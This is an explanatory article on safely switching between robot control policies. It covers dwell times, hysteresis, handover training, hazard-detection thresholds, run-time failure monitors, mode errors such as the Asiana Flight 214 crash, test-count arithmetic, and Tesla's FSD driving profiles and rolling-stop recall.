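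2. **Lazy sampling.** The program keeps its current choice if that controller's probability has not fallen. If the probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, it keeps the choice with probability 80% and otherwise draws from the controllers whose probabilities rose. This follows the Hedge probabilities with as few switches as possible.
3. **Dwell-time filter.** The machine ignores a new choice until the current controller has acted for $\tau$ steps.

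Regret is the algorithm's expected total cost minus the cost of the best single controller, chosen in hindsight. Over $T$ steps with $N$ controllers, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T \log N}$, so average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Matching the best single controller is a modest standard for a machine whose priorities change, because the best sequence of controllers could have a much lower total cost.

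In a simulation with four stable controllers, $\kappa$ was 5.2 and $\rho$ was 0.78, which requires seven steps. According to the published matrices, alternating between two of the controllers at every step multiplies the error by about 1.18 every two steps. Removing the filter made little difference when the costs varied at random, but it made errors and regret much larger when the researchers designed the costs to encourage switching between those two controllers.

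The algorithm needs a known model of the system to calculate how well the other controllers would have performed. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) drops that requirement for linear systems. Someone else specifies the next mode, and the algorithm decides when to switch and how to control the system until then. The motivating example is a doctor who chooses a patient's next treatment without knowing exactly how the patient will respond, and who could do harm by changing treatments too soon.

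At the start of each turn, the algorithm estimates the current mode's dynamics from recorded data and calculates how uncertain the estimate is. If it has enough data to certify a controller designed from this estimate, it uses that controller. Otherwise it uses a fallback that engineers already know to be stable. It then calculates the dwell time from both the current mode $k$ and the next one:

$$\tau = \max\left\{1,\ \frac{\ln\big(c_k\, c_{k+1} / \bar{\alpha}\big)}{-\ln(1 - \eta_k)}\right\}$$

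Here $c$ is a ratio that measures how unevenly a mode's Lyapunov function weights errors in different directions, and $\eta_k$ is the fraction of that function's value that the current controller removes at each step. The engineers choose $\bar{\alpha}$, the fraction of the squared error that may remain at the end of a turn, apart from the effect of noise. If $c_k = 4$, $c_{k+1} = 3$, $\bar{\alpha} = 0.5$ and $\eta_k = 0.2$, the machine must stay in the current mode for 15 steps. If the next mode has a ratio of 1.5, 12 steps are enough.

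The controller stays fixed during the turn, and the algorithm updates its estimates afterwards. Chekan and colleagues also prove limits on the error in the estimated dwell times. But their method needs a stable fallback for every mode and an initial estimate close to the truth. An earlier paper, *Learn and Control while Switching* (Chekan and Langbort, 2022), deals with switching between sets of motors. One proposed use is to hide a machine's dynamics from an attacker by changing motors as often as stability allows.

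### Chattering and hysteresis

A selector chatters when it switches back and forth rapidly around a threshold. Suppose the hospital's robot uses Careful when a person is within 4 metres and Fast otherwise. If it follows a visitor whose walking speed is between the robot's speeds under the two policies, it catches up under Fast and falls back under Careful. It therefore stays about 4 metres behind the visitor and keeps switching, even with perfect sensors. Noisy distance readings would make this worse.

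With hysteresis, the robot might change to Careful at 3.5 metres and return to Fast only at 4.5. Eslami and Yu prove that such a gap creates a dwell time. If the thresholds lie a distance $h$ either side of the middle and the measured quantity changes at a rate of at most $M$, the time between switches is at least

$$\tau_h = \frac{2h}{M}$$

If the distance to the visitor can change by at most 3 metres per second, the 1-metre gap guarantees at least a third of a second between switches, which is just enough for controllers that need 0.32 seconds.

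A dwell time of one second would need a gap of 3 metres between the two switching distances. If that gap were centred on 4 metres, Fast would continue until the person was 2.5 metres away. The hospital could instead switch to Careful at 4 metres and back to Fast at 7, which takes longer but keeps the original safety distance.

The proof assumes that the measurement changes smoothly. A sensor fault could make the person appear a metre closer for a single reading and trigger an immediate switch, so a robot with unreliable sensors still needs a timer or a filter on its readings.

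### Emergencies during a compulsory dwell time

A compulsory dwell time can stop the robot from switching when it most needs to. If Fast has just taken over at 1.5 metres per second and must stay in control for 0.32 seconds, the robot travels 0.48 metres before it can start to brake. It then needs another 0.75 metres to stop. Efimov and colleagues describe the same effect in their dwell-time supervisor, which assigns controllers to different ranges of a machine's output. During the dwell time, the output can pass through several ranges without the controllers for those ranges taking over.

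*Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (Lu and Mo, 2022) resolves this conflict by applying the dwell time only to the backup controller. The machine switches to the backup as soon as the error reaches a threshold $M$, even if the main controller has only just taken over. The backup must then run for $t$ steps before the main controller can return.

One published comparison, which shows a single representative trial, used a controller that was learning from noisy data. Without a backup, a badly estimated controller made the error grow exponentially. With a backup that acted for only one step at a time, the error oscillated around the threshold. When the backup acted for 30 steps, the error settled after a single switch.

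Lu and Mo also prove that, for a linear system, the average cost stays finite even if the main controller is unstable. If the main controller is stable and $t$ is long enough, the extra cost of the backup falls very quickly as the threshold $M$ rises. But a high threshold also lets the error grow larger before the backup acts.

If the system can switch to the backup immediately, the backup may have to stay in control longer. In the two-matrix example, suppose Controller 2 is the backup and an emergency interrupts Controller 1 after every step. The errors grow by 28% per cycle if Controller 2 runs for five steps each time, but shrink by 23% if it runs for six.

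An average dwell time is another solution, because its allowance $N_0$ can cover an emergency switch. But several emergencies in a row could use it up, forcing the selector to break either the stability condition or the emergency rule. With Lu and Mo's rule, the backup is always available, but the backup must be able to handle any new danger that appears during its compulsory turn.

### Why the guarantees do not carry over to neural policies

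To calculate a dwell time from $\kappa$ and $\rho$, engineers need to know that both constants hold from every state the machine may reach. They can derive the constants from a known linear model. For a neural policy on a walking robot, they can push the simulated robot in many ways and measure how quickly it recovers, but these tests may miss the worst case. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their assumptions may be hard to verify for complex decision processes.

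Chekan and colleagues' method learns the model, but only a linear one. Lu and Mo's rule can run without a model if engineers have a stable backup, but their proof also covers only linear systems and controllers. Engineers therefore have to choose a dwell time for neural policies by testing, without a proof of stability.

The two controllers in the example can also recover from any state, so neither can fail because of a bad handover. In some states, a walking policy cannot keep the robot from falling, and if the previous policy leaves the robot in one of them, waiting longer before the next switch will not prevent the fall.

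### States the next policy has never met

*Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Gigliotti, Maiorana et al., 2026) distinguishes between a policy that finishes and one that a selector interrupts. Engineers can train a policy to finish in a state from which the next one can start. If the selector interrupts it at an arbitrary moment, the robot may be in mid-stride, leaning over or turning quickly, and the policy was not trained to make that state suitable for a handover.

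The next policy may also lack the right memory. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, built a policy for a 90-centimetre humanoid that cannot measure its own speed directly. The policy infers the robot's speed from a memory of recent camera images and joint readings. This memory also holds information about ground that is no longer in the camera's view. If a selector activated a separate network of this kind with an empty memory, the network would have to build up that memory while the robot was moving.

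Comparing written descriptions of two policies does not show whether one can take over from the other. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports on two sets of rules that shared 77 conditions and had no conflicts between them, but still disagreed on 48.6% of new states. The paper concludes that engineers have to check compatibility on the machine's actual states.

Most systems avoid the problem by stopping the robot before the next policy starts. Gigliotti and colleagues object that this wastes useful momentum, for instance when a running robot has to jump. For the hospital's wheeled robot, stopping between Fast and Careful would take only a few seconds, but a legged robot may need a special policy to stop safely.

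### Preparing policies for the handover

Engineers can train each policy from the states in which the previous policy leaves the robot. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026), the researchers train the first policy, run it many times, and save the complete simulator state whenever it succeeds. They then start the next policy's training runs from randomly chosen saved states, and repeat this for each later policy in the chain. To check the handovers, they compare each policy's success rate within the chain with its success rate alone.

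This comparison matters because small failure rates compound. If each handover succeeds 95% of the time, all ten handovers in a task succeed only about 60% of the time. The procedure saves only states in which the earlier policy succeeded, so it does not prepare the next policy to take over when the earlier one is interrupted halfway through.

*PingpongDuo* (2026) trains humanoid robots to play table tennis doubles using one policy for footwork and another for striking the ball. Each policy trains from states that the other produces, including the speeds of the body and joints, so the robot does not have to return to a standard pose between movements. The paper shows a rally in which two real robots take turns hitting the ball and make four consecutive returns against a human. The handovers can therefore work on hardware, but a single rally does not give a failure rate.

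Training for every handover becomes laborious as the number of policies grows. Three policies have six possible handovers, counting each direction separately, and ten policies have 90. Retraining a policy can also change the states in which it hands over control, so engineers may have to collect new starting states for the others.

Another approach is to change how the outgoing policy ends. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) trains a network to recognise states from which the next policy can start, and rewards the outgoing policy for finishing in one. Near the end of a movement, *SkillWeave* (2026) chooses among the actions that the outgoing policy proposes, favouring those that bring the arm and hand closer to the next policy's usual starting positions. It does this without changing the next policy or training a separate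 one for the transition. Both methods need time to finish the movement, so they suit planned handovers better than emergencies.

A transition policy can act between the old policy and the next one. In *Training Transition Policies via Distribution Matching for Complex Tasks* (2021), a second network determines at each step whether the transition policy continues or hands over. This network's reward is positive if the next policy completes its task and negative if it fails. The original policies need no further training. *Learning to Ball* (2025) instead trains the transition policy together with the policies on either side. Its simulated basketball player uses a separate gathering policy to move from dribbling to shooting or passing.

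Gigliotti and colleagues reviewed these and other approaches and found none that keeps the original policies frozen, inserts a transition between them, and allows a switch at any moment. They also note that existing transition policies choose when to hand over but not which of the acceptable states to aim for. A running robot about to jump might do best to aim for a fast state, even if a slow one is also acceptable.

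Engineers can also make the switch gradual. *Sim-to-Real Learning for Humanoid Box Loco-Manipulation* (2023) describes a humanoid with separate policies for tasks such as walking, standing and picking up a box. At each switch, the robot gradually blends from the old policy's commands to the new policy's over ten time steps. The researchers used the same blending during training and saved the last command along with the robot's state, so each new policy learned to start while its commands were still blended with the old policy's.

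For a preference-conditioned policy, the theorem by Eslami and Yu suggests how slowly the selector should change the weights, if we treat them as adjustable parameters of the controller. Let $r$ be the fastest rate at which the weights change and $L$ the sensitivity of the Lyapunov function to that change. The theorem then requires

$$\gamma > L\,r$$

If $\gamma$ is 1 per second and $L$ is 2, the weights must change by less than 0.5 per second, so moving a weight from 0 to 1 would take more than two seconds. Engineers would not normally know $\gamma$ or $L$ for a neural policy, but they could test several rates and use one well below the rate at which falls begin.

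### Robots that change behaviour in mid-run

Recent experiments show that real robots can change skills while moving. In *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025), a legged robot changed gait on a user's command. The paper also reports that, during a ten-second sequence of switches, the joints followed their reference movements with an average accuracy of about 91%. It describes the transitions as smooth, but tracking accuracy does not measure how often a switch would make the robot fall.

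Chen and colleagues trained the changes between skills directly. They first trained separate policies for walking and for parkour movements, such as vaulting over a box, and then trained one network to imitate them all. They then rewarded this network for moving between walking and the other skills, without giving it a label for the skill to use. With the final network, the robot crossed obstacles indoors and outdoors using its depth camera and a velocity command. Because one network performs all the skills, it keeps its memory when the behaviour changes. However, an operator cannot select a skill directly, and engineers cannot replace one skill without retraining the shared network.

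These robots changed gaits or skills, whereas the hospital wants to change the balance between speed and safety. There is less evidence for that on real robots, since most published tests of preference-conditioned robots kept the weights fixed throughout a run, and AMOR's pirouette followed a rehearsed schedule. Gigliotti and colleagues recommend measuring how often a handover succeeds, how much time and movement it takes, and how far it displaces the robot. For the hospital's robot, testers could change the weights at random moments during simulated deliveries and compare the rate of contacts in the next few seconds with the rate in deliveries at fixed weights.

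## Misread contexts, late switches and testing

A smooth handover doesn't help if the selector misreads the context or switches too late. Selectors rely on detectors that make mistakes, so engineers have to decide how likely a hazard must be before the robot slows down and how long the robot can wait for more evidence.

### How likely a hazard has to be

Let $p$ be the probability that the next stretch of corridor holds a hazard, such as a person about to step out of a doorway. Using Careful there costs a delay, $d$, whether or not the hazard is real. Using Fast avoids the delay, but if the hazard is real it adds an expected harm, $h$, compared with Careful. The robot should therefore use Careful when

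$$p\,h > d, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > \frac{d}{h}$$

Suppose Careful takes 3 seconds longer than Fast on each stretch. Using Fast in a hazard raises the chance of contact by one percentage point, and the hospital would give up 10 minutes to avoid that increase. The threshold is then 3/600, so the robot should slow down whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 0.5%.

Suppose also that 1% of stretches hold a hazard. The robot's detector raises an alarm for 95% of hazards (its sensitivity) and for 5% of safe stretches. In fog, which an outdoor route between two hospital buildings might meet, the sensitivity falls to 50%. Over 10,000 stretches, the detector produces these results:

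| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 590 | 545 |
| Real hazards among them | 95 (16%) | 50 (9%) |
| Stretches without an alarm | 9,410 | 9,455 |
| Missed hazards among them | 5 (0.05%) | 50 (0.53%) |

In clear air, about five alarms in six are false, but the robot should act on all of them, because the 16% chance that an alarm is real is far above the 0.5% threshold for acting. Staff who see mostly false alarms may want to make the detector less sensitive, which would be a mistake because a missed detection does far more harm than a false alarm.

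Without a detector, the risk would be 1% on every stretch, and the robot would have to use Careful everywhere. When the detector is silent, the risk falls to 0.05%, which is low enough to use Fast. In fog, the risk during silence is 0.53%, which is above the threshold, so Careful should become the default whether or not there is an alarm. A slightly higher sensitivity, about 53%, would make the detector useful again, but if fog also doubled the share of stretches with a hazard, the required sensitivity would be about 77%.

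Real detectors can lose this much. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that the sensitivity of a program that finds drones in camera images fell from 92% in clear air to 38% in light to moderate synthetic fog. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), sensitivity dropped much more sharply than the share of detections that were correct. An operator who checked only whether alarms were right might therefore not notice that the detector was missing most hazards.

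### How far away the switch has to happen

A selector can reduce false alarms by waiting for several readings to agree, but the robot keeps moving while it waits. If the robot takes time $t$ to confirm a hazard and then brakes at a rate $a$, the distance it needs to stop from speed $v$ is

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

For a robot that takes 0.3 seconds to confirm a hazard and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, this gives:

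| Speed | While confirming | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.5 m | 1.1 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.9 m | 1.1 m | 2.0 m |

The switching condition has to depend on speed, because a rule that switches when a person is within one metre would switch earlier than necessary at 1 metre per second and a metre too late at 3. The selector could compare the distance to the nearest person with the formula's result plus a margin, which would have to be larger if the person was walking towards the robot.

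A faster robot also has less time to confirm a hazard before switching. During an extra 0.2 seconds of checking, it travels 0.2 metres at 1 metre per second and 0.6 metres at 3 metres per second. Waiting reduces the selector's uncertainty about the hazard, but it also reduces $h$, which counts only the harm that switching would prevent. Once the robot is too close to stop in time, switching can only soften the impact.

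*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) shows the trade-off in simulation. Its emergency brake waits for consecutive sensor scans to agree, which keeps false alarms low. It braked in 99.95% of avoidable collisions with a vehicle ahead, but in only 75.8% of those with a vehicle crossing its path. It also braked unnecessarily in 1.12% of harmless crossings. The paper presents the brake as a last resort, and the main driving system is expected to deal with most crossing vehicles first.

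### Measurements of run-time monitors

Monitors on real robots have caught most failures, though in small trials. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a reel-packing robot that detected 15 of 18 failures and recovered from 13 of them. It had no false triggers in 40 trials, but that is too few to rule out a rate of several per cent. The program takes 0.18 to 0.2 seconds to process each set of observations. That delay would be acceptable at a packing table, but a robot moving at 3 metres per second would travel more than half a metre in that time.

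*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a failure monitor that reads the internal activity of the policy's network. On a physical robot working at a stove, it caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. Half of its warnings came at least two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, explains that such monitors can detect a failure before it is visible in the scene, but engineers have to refit them for each policy. A robot with five separate policies would need five fitted monitors, though a single monitor that observes the robot from outside can serve all five.

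Results from ordinary driving are much weaker. *BATON* (2026) tested programs that predict when a driver will take over from a driver-assistance system. When allowed one false alarm per hour, the best program predicted 28% of takeovers. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a monitor detected 33% of 308 takeovers, and only 20% at least one second early. It raised false alarms in 2.3% of ordinary driving windows. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to danger, so these figures probably understate how well a monitor could predict actual failures.

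Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what the machine does after an alarm. *ICanC* (2025) describes a vehicle that switches on a light to help its camera when it detects a possible danger in the dark. In physical tests with pedestrians, only 57% of its alarms were right, but this hardly matters because switching on the light unnecessarily does almost no harm. The vehicle also missed 27% of the dangers, which is a more serious fault.

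Resetting a task is much more expensive. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied two policies for a simulated robot arm under a rule that stops the arm at every alarm, resets it and tries again. They assumed that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful attempt. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for some time. The figures for one of the policies imply the following results for every 1,000 attempts:

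| | Number | Effect of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped early | 121 | saves 0.09 resets | 11 resets saved |
| Successful attempts interrupted | 63 | costs 1.24 resets | 78 resets lost |

The monitor would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. The researchers had tuned it for 5%, but the rate on new attempts was 7.3%. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could tolerate a rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy and on which successful attempts it interrupted.

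Many alarms also came too late. The researchers restored the simulator to saved moments in failing attempts and tried again from each to find out when the attempt could still succeed. A scripted recovery movement had a reasonable chance of rescuing 33 of 66 failures, but the last opportunity typically came at step 64, and the monitor's alarms came at step 133 on average. Using the recovery movement instead of a reset made false alarms much less harmful, but still gave no clear benefit over ignoring the monitor. These results cover only timeouts in simulation. Each correct alarm would be far more valuable if it prevented an injury, so a monitor for injuries could justify a higher false-alarm rate.

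### When selector and policy fail together

A selector offers little protection if it fails for the same reason as the policy. Suppose Fast overlooks a person 1% of the time and the selector's hazard detector does so 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both overlook the same person once in 2,000 cases. If both rely on one camera, glare may make them fail together as often as once in 100 cases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls this a common cause failure and recommends checking whether a component and its guard rely on similar input data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that shared errors in sensing, timing or models can also defeat the fallback.

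A possible example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) driver-assistance system, which the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating. FSD observes the road only through cameras, and a separate degradation detection system should recognise poor visibility and warn the driver to respond. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detection system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

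Poor visibility may therefore have caused both the driving system and the warning that should have made the driver take over to fail. NHTSA is still investigating and has not established a defect. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. In the stopping-distance formula, $t$ should include both delays and the driver's reaction time.

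Adding a different kind of sensor can help reveal errors. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes earlier work that does this by comparing camera images with readings from lidar, a laser scanner. But the same conditions, such as fog, can impair both sensors. *Fog-FWL* (2026) reports that the usual way of processing lidar signals discards most reflections from objects in dense fog. The camera and the lidar might then both miss an object on the road, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

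Shared failures may still account for only a small part of the total risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that, in its model, a car's perception and its driving policy rarely mishandled the same hazard. More often, the policy mishandled a hazard that perception had detected correctly. This result depends on the model's assumption that perception rarely fails, which may not hold in fog.

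### Situations that fit no listed context

The hospital's rule table defaults to Careful when no row applies, but an unfamiliar situation can still match a row. If a pipe bursts in a staff corridor and the cleaners have not yet marked the floor as wet, the map shows only a staff corridor. The robot therefore selects Balanced instead of defaulting to Careful, and drives into the water.

Engineers can add a monitor that checks whether the robot's observations resemble its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends watching for both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot. Detection takes longer when engineers do not know what kind of change to expect. In tests on predicting the paths of road vehicles, *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection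 for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports an average delay of 8.2 steps for a known change and 12.4 for an unknown one. The false-alarm rate stayed stable, but a robot moving at constant speed would travel about 50% farther before reacting to the unknown change.

More detectors cover more situations but also raise more false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a detector for erratic actions with one for lack of progress, and acknowledges that the two may not cover every failure. If each detector raises false alarms 5% of the time and the robot acts on every alarm, the combined rate can reach 10%. That would be acceptable for the hospital's robot, which loses three seconds per false alarm, but not for the robot arm that has to reset.

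The careful policy may also be unsafe in an unfamiliar situation, because engineers trained it under the same limited range of conditions. A verified backup is also limited, since its proof covers only the conditions that engineers specified. If the robot can stop without blocking anyone, it may do better to stop and call a member of staff.

### People who misjudge the active mode

Operators can also be wrong about which mode the machine is in. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong because the machine is in another. For example, a dispatcher who thinks the robot is using Careful might send it through a crowded lobby when an earlier override has left it on Fast.

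A mode error contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco on July 6, 2013. NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, from the US accident investigation board, describes what happened:

1. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, because it was below the altitude set in the autopilot.
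2. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally controls speed by adjusting engine thrust, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.
3. Neither of the two pilots nor the observer noticed the change. The aircraft slowed down with its engines still at idle.
4. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to abort the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

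The pilot told investigators that he had thought the autothrottle was "always working", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the automation inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. Fatigue contributed too.

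Sarter and Woods had warned about such errors long before in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*. They argued that each added mode gives operators more to know and monitor, and that designers who add modes without helping people keep track of them create new kinds of error. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* attributes mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding how it behaves, and predicting when it will change. A dispatcher could know that the robot was using Careful and still wrongly assume that Careful always stops for people, or fail to foresee that the robot will speed up when visiting time ends.

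These difficulties are probably greater with a preference-conditioned policy, because weights such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 do not correspond to a named mode whose behaviour people already know. A learned selector like AMOR's changes the weights too quickly for anyone to follow.

The usual remedy is to display the active mode. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes indicator lamps and green or white text on pilots' main displays, and reports that an airline industry association had called for action against common mode errors. Flight 214 crashed five years after that article, and three people in the cockpit missed the change to HOLD. Displays are therefore weak protection when the crew is busy or tired. Better training can help operators understand what each mode does, but they still have to notice which one is active.

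Safety depends less on the operator's attention when essential protections stay on in every mode. WGBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014) recounts Asiana's argument that the autothrottle should have maintained a proper speed even in HOLD. The hospital could apply the same principle by limiting the robot's speed near people under every policy. A dispatcher's mistake about the mode would then waste time but be less likely to injure anyone. The robot could also sound a tone before it speeds up.

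### How many tests the switches need

Testers who run each policy separately for a whole delivery never test a switch between policies. They need to test switches in both directions, because the robot passes through different states when it brakes from Fast into Careful than when it speeds up again. They also need to test each switch in every context, since one that works on a dry floor may fail on a wet one.

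With five policies there are $5 \times 4 = 20$ ordered handovers, and with six contexts there are 120 combinations. If a combination fails with probability $q$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need enough runs for that chance to be at most 5% when $q$ is 1%:

$$0.99^{\,n} \leq 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

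That means about 300 failure-free runs for each combination, or 36,000 in all. At two minutes per run, one robot would need 50 days of continuous testing. A single failure raises the requirement for that combination to 473 runs. Even if the true failure rate were only 0.1% for every combination, about 31 of the 120 combinations would have at least one failure in their first 300 runs.

The 95% confidence also applies to each combination separately. If all 120 had a failure rate of exactly 1%, about six would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them together, testers would need about 775 failure-free runs of each combination, or 93,000 in total.

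Robot researchers usually run far fewer tests. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, warns that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials per task for detailed comparisons. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a team that does 50 hardware runs for each combination of task, policy and condition. Even if all 50 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%.

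Simulation makes thousands of runs practical, but the simulator may not reproduce the real robot's failures. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real runs with many simulated ones, aiming for valid confidence intervals on real performance. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, one such method reduces the number of hardware runs needed by up to a quarter when real and simulated results correlate strongly, but not at all when the correlation is near zero. Cutting 36,000 runs by a quarter would still leave 27,000, so this method is not enough by itself.

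Testers can use simulation more efficiently by searching for failures, an approach known as falsification, than by switching policies at random moments. A search program varies the robot's speed, the floor's grip and the timing of the switch, and concentrates on combinations that bring the robot closest to a fall or a collision. Engineers can fix the faults it finds before hardware tests begin. The search should also cover intermediate conditions. In the drone-detection tests, most of the loss occurred in a narrow range of moderate fog, so testing only clear air and thick fog would have missed most of it. A search that finds no failures does not establish a failure rate, because its runs do not represent ordinary use.

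Engineers usually cannot check every possible state. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that the number of states in complex systems grows too quickly to check them all, and that monitoring the robot at run time scales better but gives weaker guarantees.

Restricting the permitted handovers reduces the work more directly. If every switch has to pass through Careful, five policies have only eight handovers, four into Careful and four out of it. The hospital can also allow only Careful and one other policy in the three most dangerous contexts:

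| Restriction | Combinations | Runs at 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 36,000 |
| Every switch passes through Careful | 48 | 14,400 |
| Also, only two policies in three of the contexts | 30 | 9,000 |

The last row applies only if the robot switches to a permitted policy before it enters a restricted context. If a corridor becomes dangerous while the robot is in it, testers also have to cover emergency switches from the policies that are not permitted there.

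Passing through Careful takes extra time because the robot must slow down and complete any dwell time before it can use another policy. But the robot can still make an emergency switch to Careful from any policy, and testers can concentrate on the handovers that matter most for safety. The hospital could further reduce the range of states by allowing non-urgent switches only below a set speed, such as 1 metre per second.

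## Driving profiles and speed limits around people

Some commercial machines already change their balance between speed and caution while running. A Tesla driver can change it with a scroll button on the steering wheel. Many factory robots have a sensor that changes it when someone comes near. The driver's choice can increase the risk to people outside the car, whereas a factory worker cannot give up the sensor's protection to make the robot faster.

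### From rolling stops to Mad Max

Tesla's FSD has offered driving profiles for several years. InsideEVs describes an early version with three profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. Chill kept a larger distance from the car in front and less often changed lanes to gain speed. Average and Assertive permitted rolling stops, in which the car passes a stop sign without making the full stop the law requires.

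Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) gives the exact rule. The car could roll through a junction at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 kilometres per hour) only if all seven of these conditions held:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the FSD profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road into the junction has a stop sign.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour.
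4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. Visibility was sufficient as it approached.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

Otherwise the car came to a complete stop. This is a written rule like those in the hospital's table, with the driver's preference as one of its conditions. Its weakness is that the fourth and fifth conditions depend on what the car detects. If the cameras missed a cyclist, the car could roll through, whereas a compulsory stop would give the car and driver more time to detect the cyclist.

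Tesla released the rolling-stop function in October 2020. It discussed the function with NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided on January 20 to disable it with a software update. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with rolling stops, but recalled the cars because the function increased the risk of collision.

The profiles themselves survived. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) dates the slowest profile, Sloth, to October 2025 and the return of the fastest, Mad Max, to an update shortly afterwards. Tesla defines five profiles in the US edition of its owner's manual, under the heading Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*:

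| Profile | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

Of the five profile definitions, only Sloth's refers to the speed limit, and none gives a maximum speed. The car's speed also depends on posted limits, surrounding traffic, navigation data and records from other Teslas, so a driver can't tell from the profile how fast the car will go.

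No public source shows how Tesla builds the profiles. They may be separate learned policies, one network that takes the profile as an input, or settings in a planner. According to the release notes for the new profiles, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the profile now affects behaviour more strongly, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. Any of the three designs could produce these effects. Tesla's profiles are therefore useful evidence about giving drivers a choice, but not about how well reinforcement learning supplies the options.

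Sloth is the default, but the car saves the driver's last choice and uses it on the next drive. A driver who selects Mad Max on an empty motorway on Sunday will start in Mad Max outside a school on Monday, unless they change it. In the hospital's table, the dispatcher's overrides expire at the end of a delivery, which avoids this problem.

Drivers in other countries have different choices. The Australian version offered Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry but not Mad Max when The Driven tried it in June 2026. The Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* has no profiles. Drivers there set a maximum speed, either directly or as a fixed percentage above the detected limit, and the software adjusts the car's speed below that maximum. The American profiles are closer to preference weights than to a limit like this.

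### Who answers for the chosen profile

Tesla holds the driver responsible. It states in the American manual, "You are driving Model S at all times", and warns in the release notes for Mad Max that FSD's speed may differ from the speed limit and that the driver must control it. When police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, the driver blamed the software. The police replied that drivers remain legally responsible whatever assistance they use, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*.

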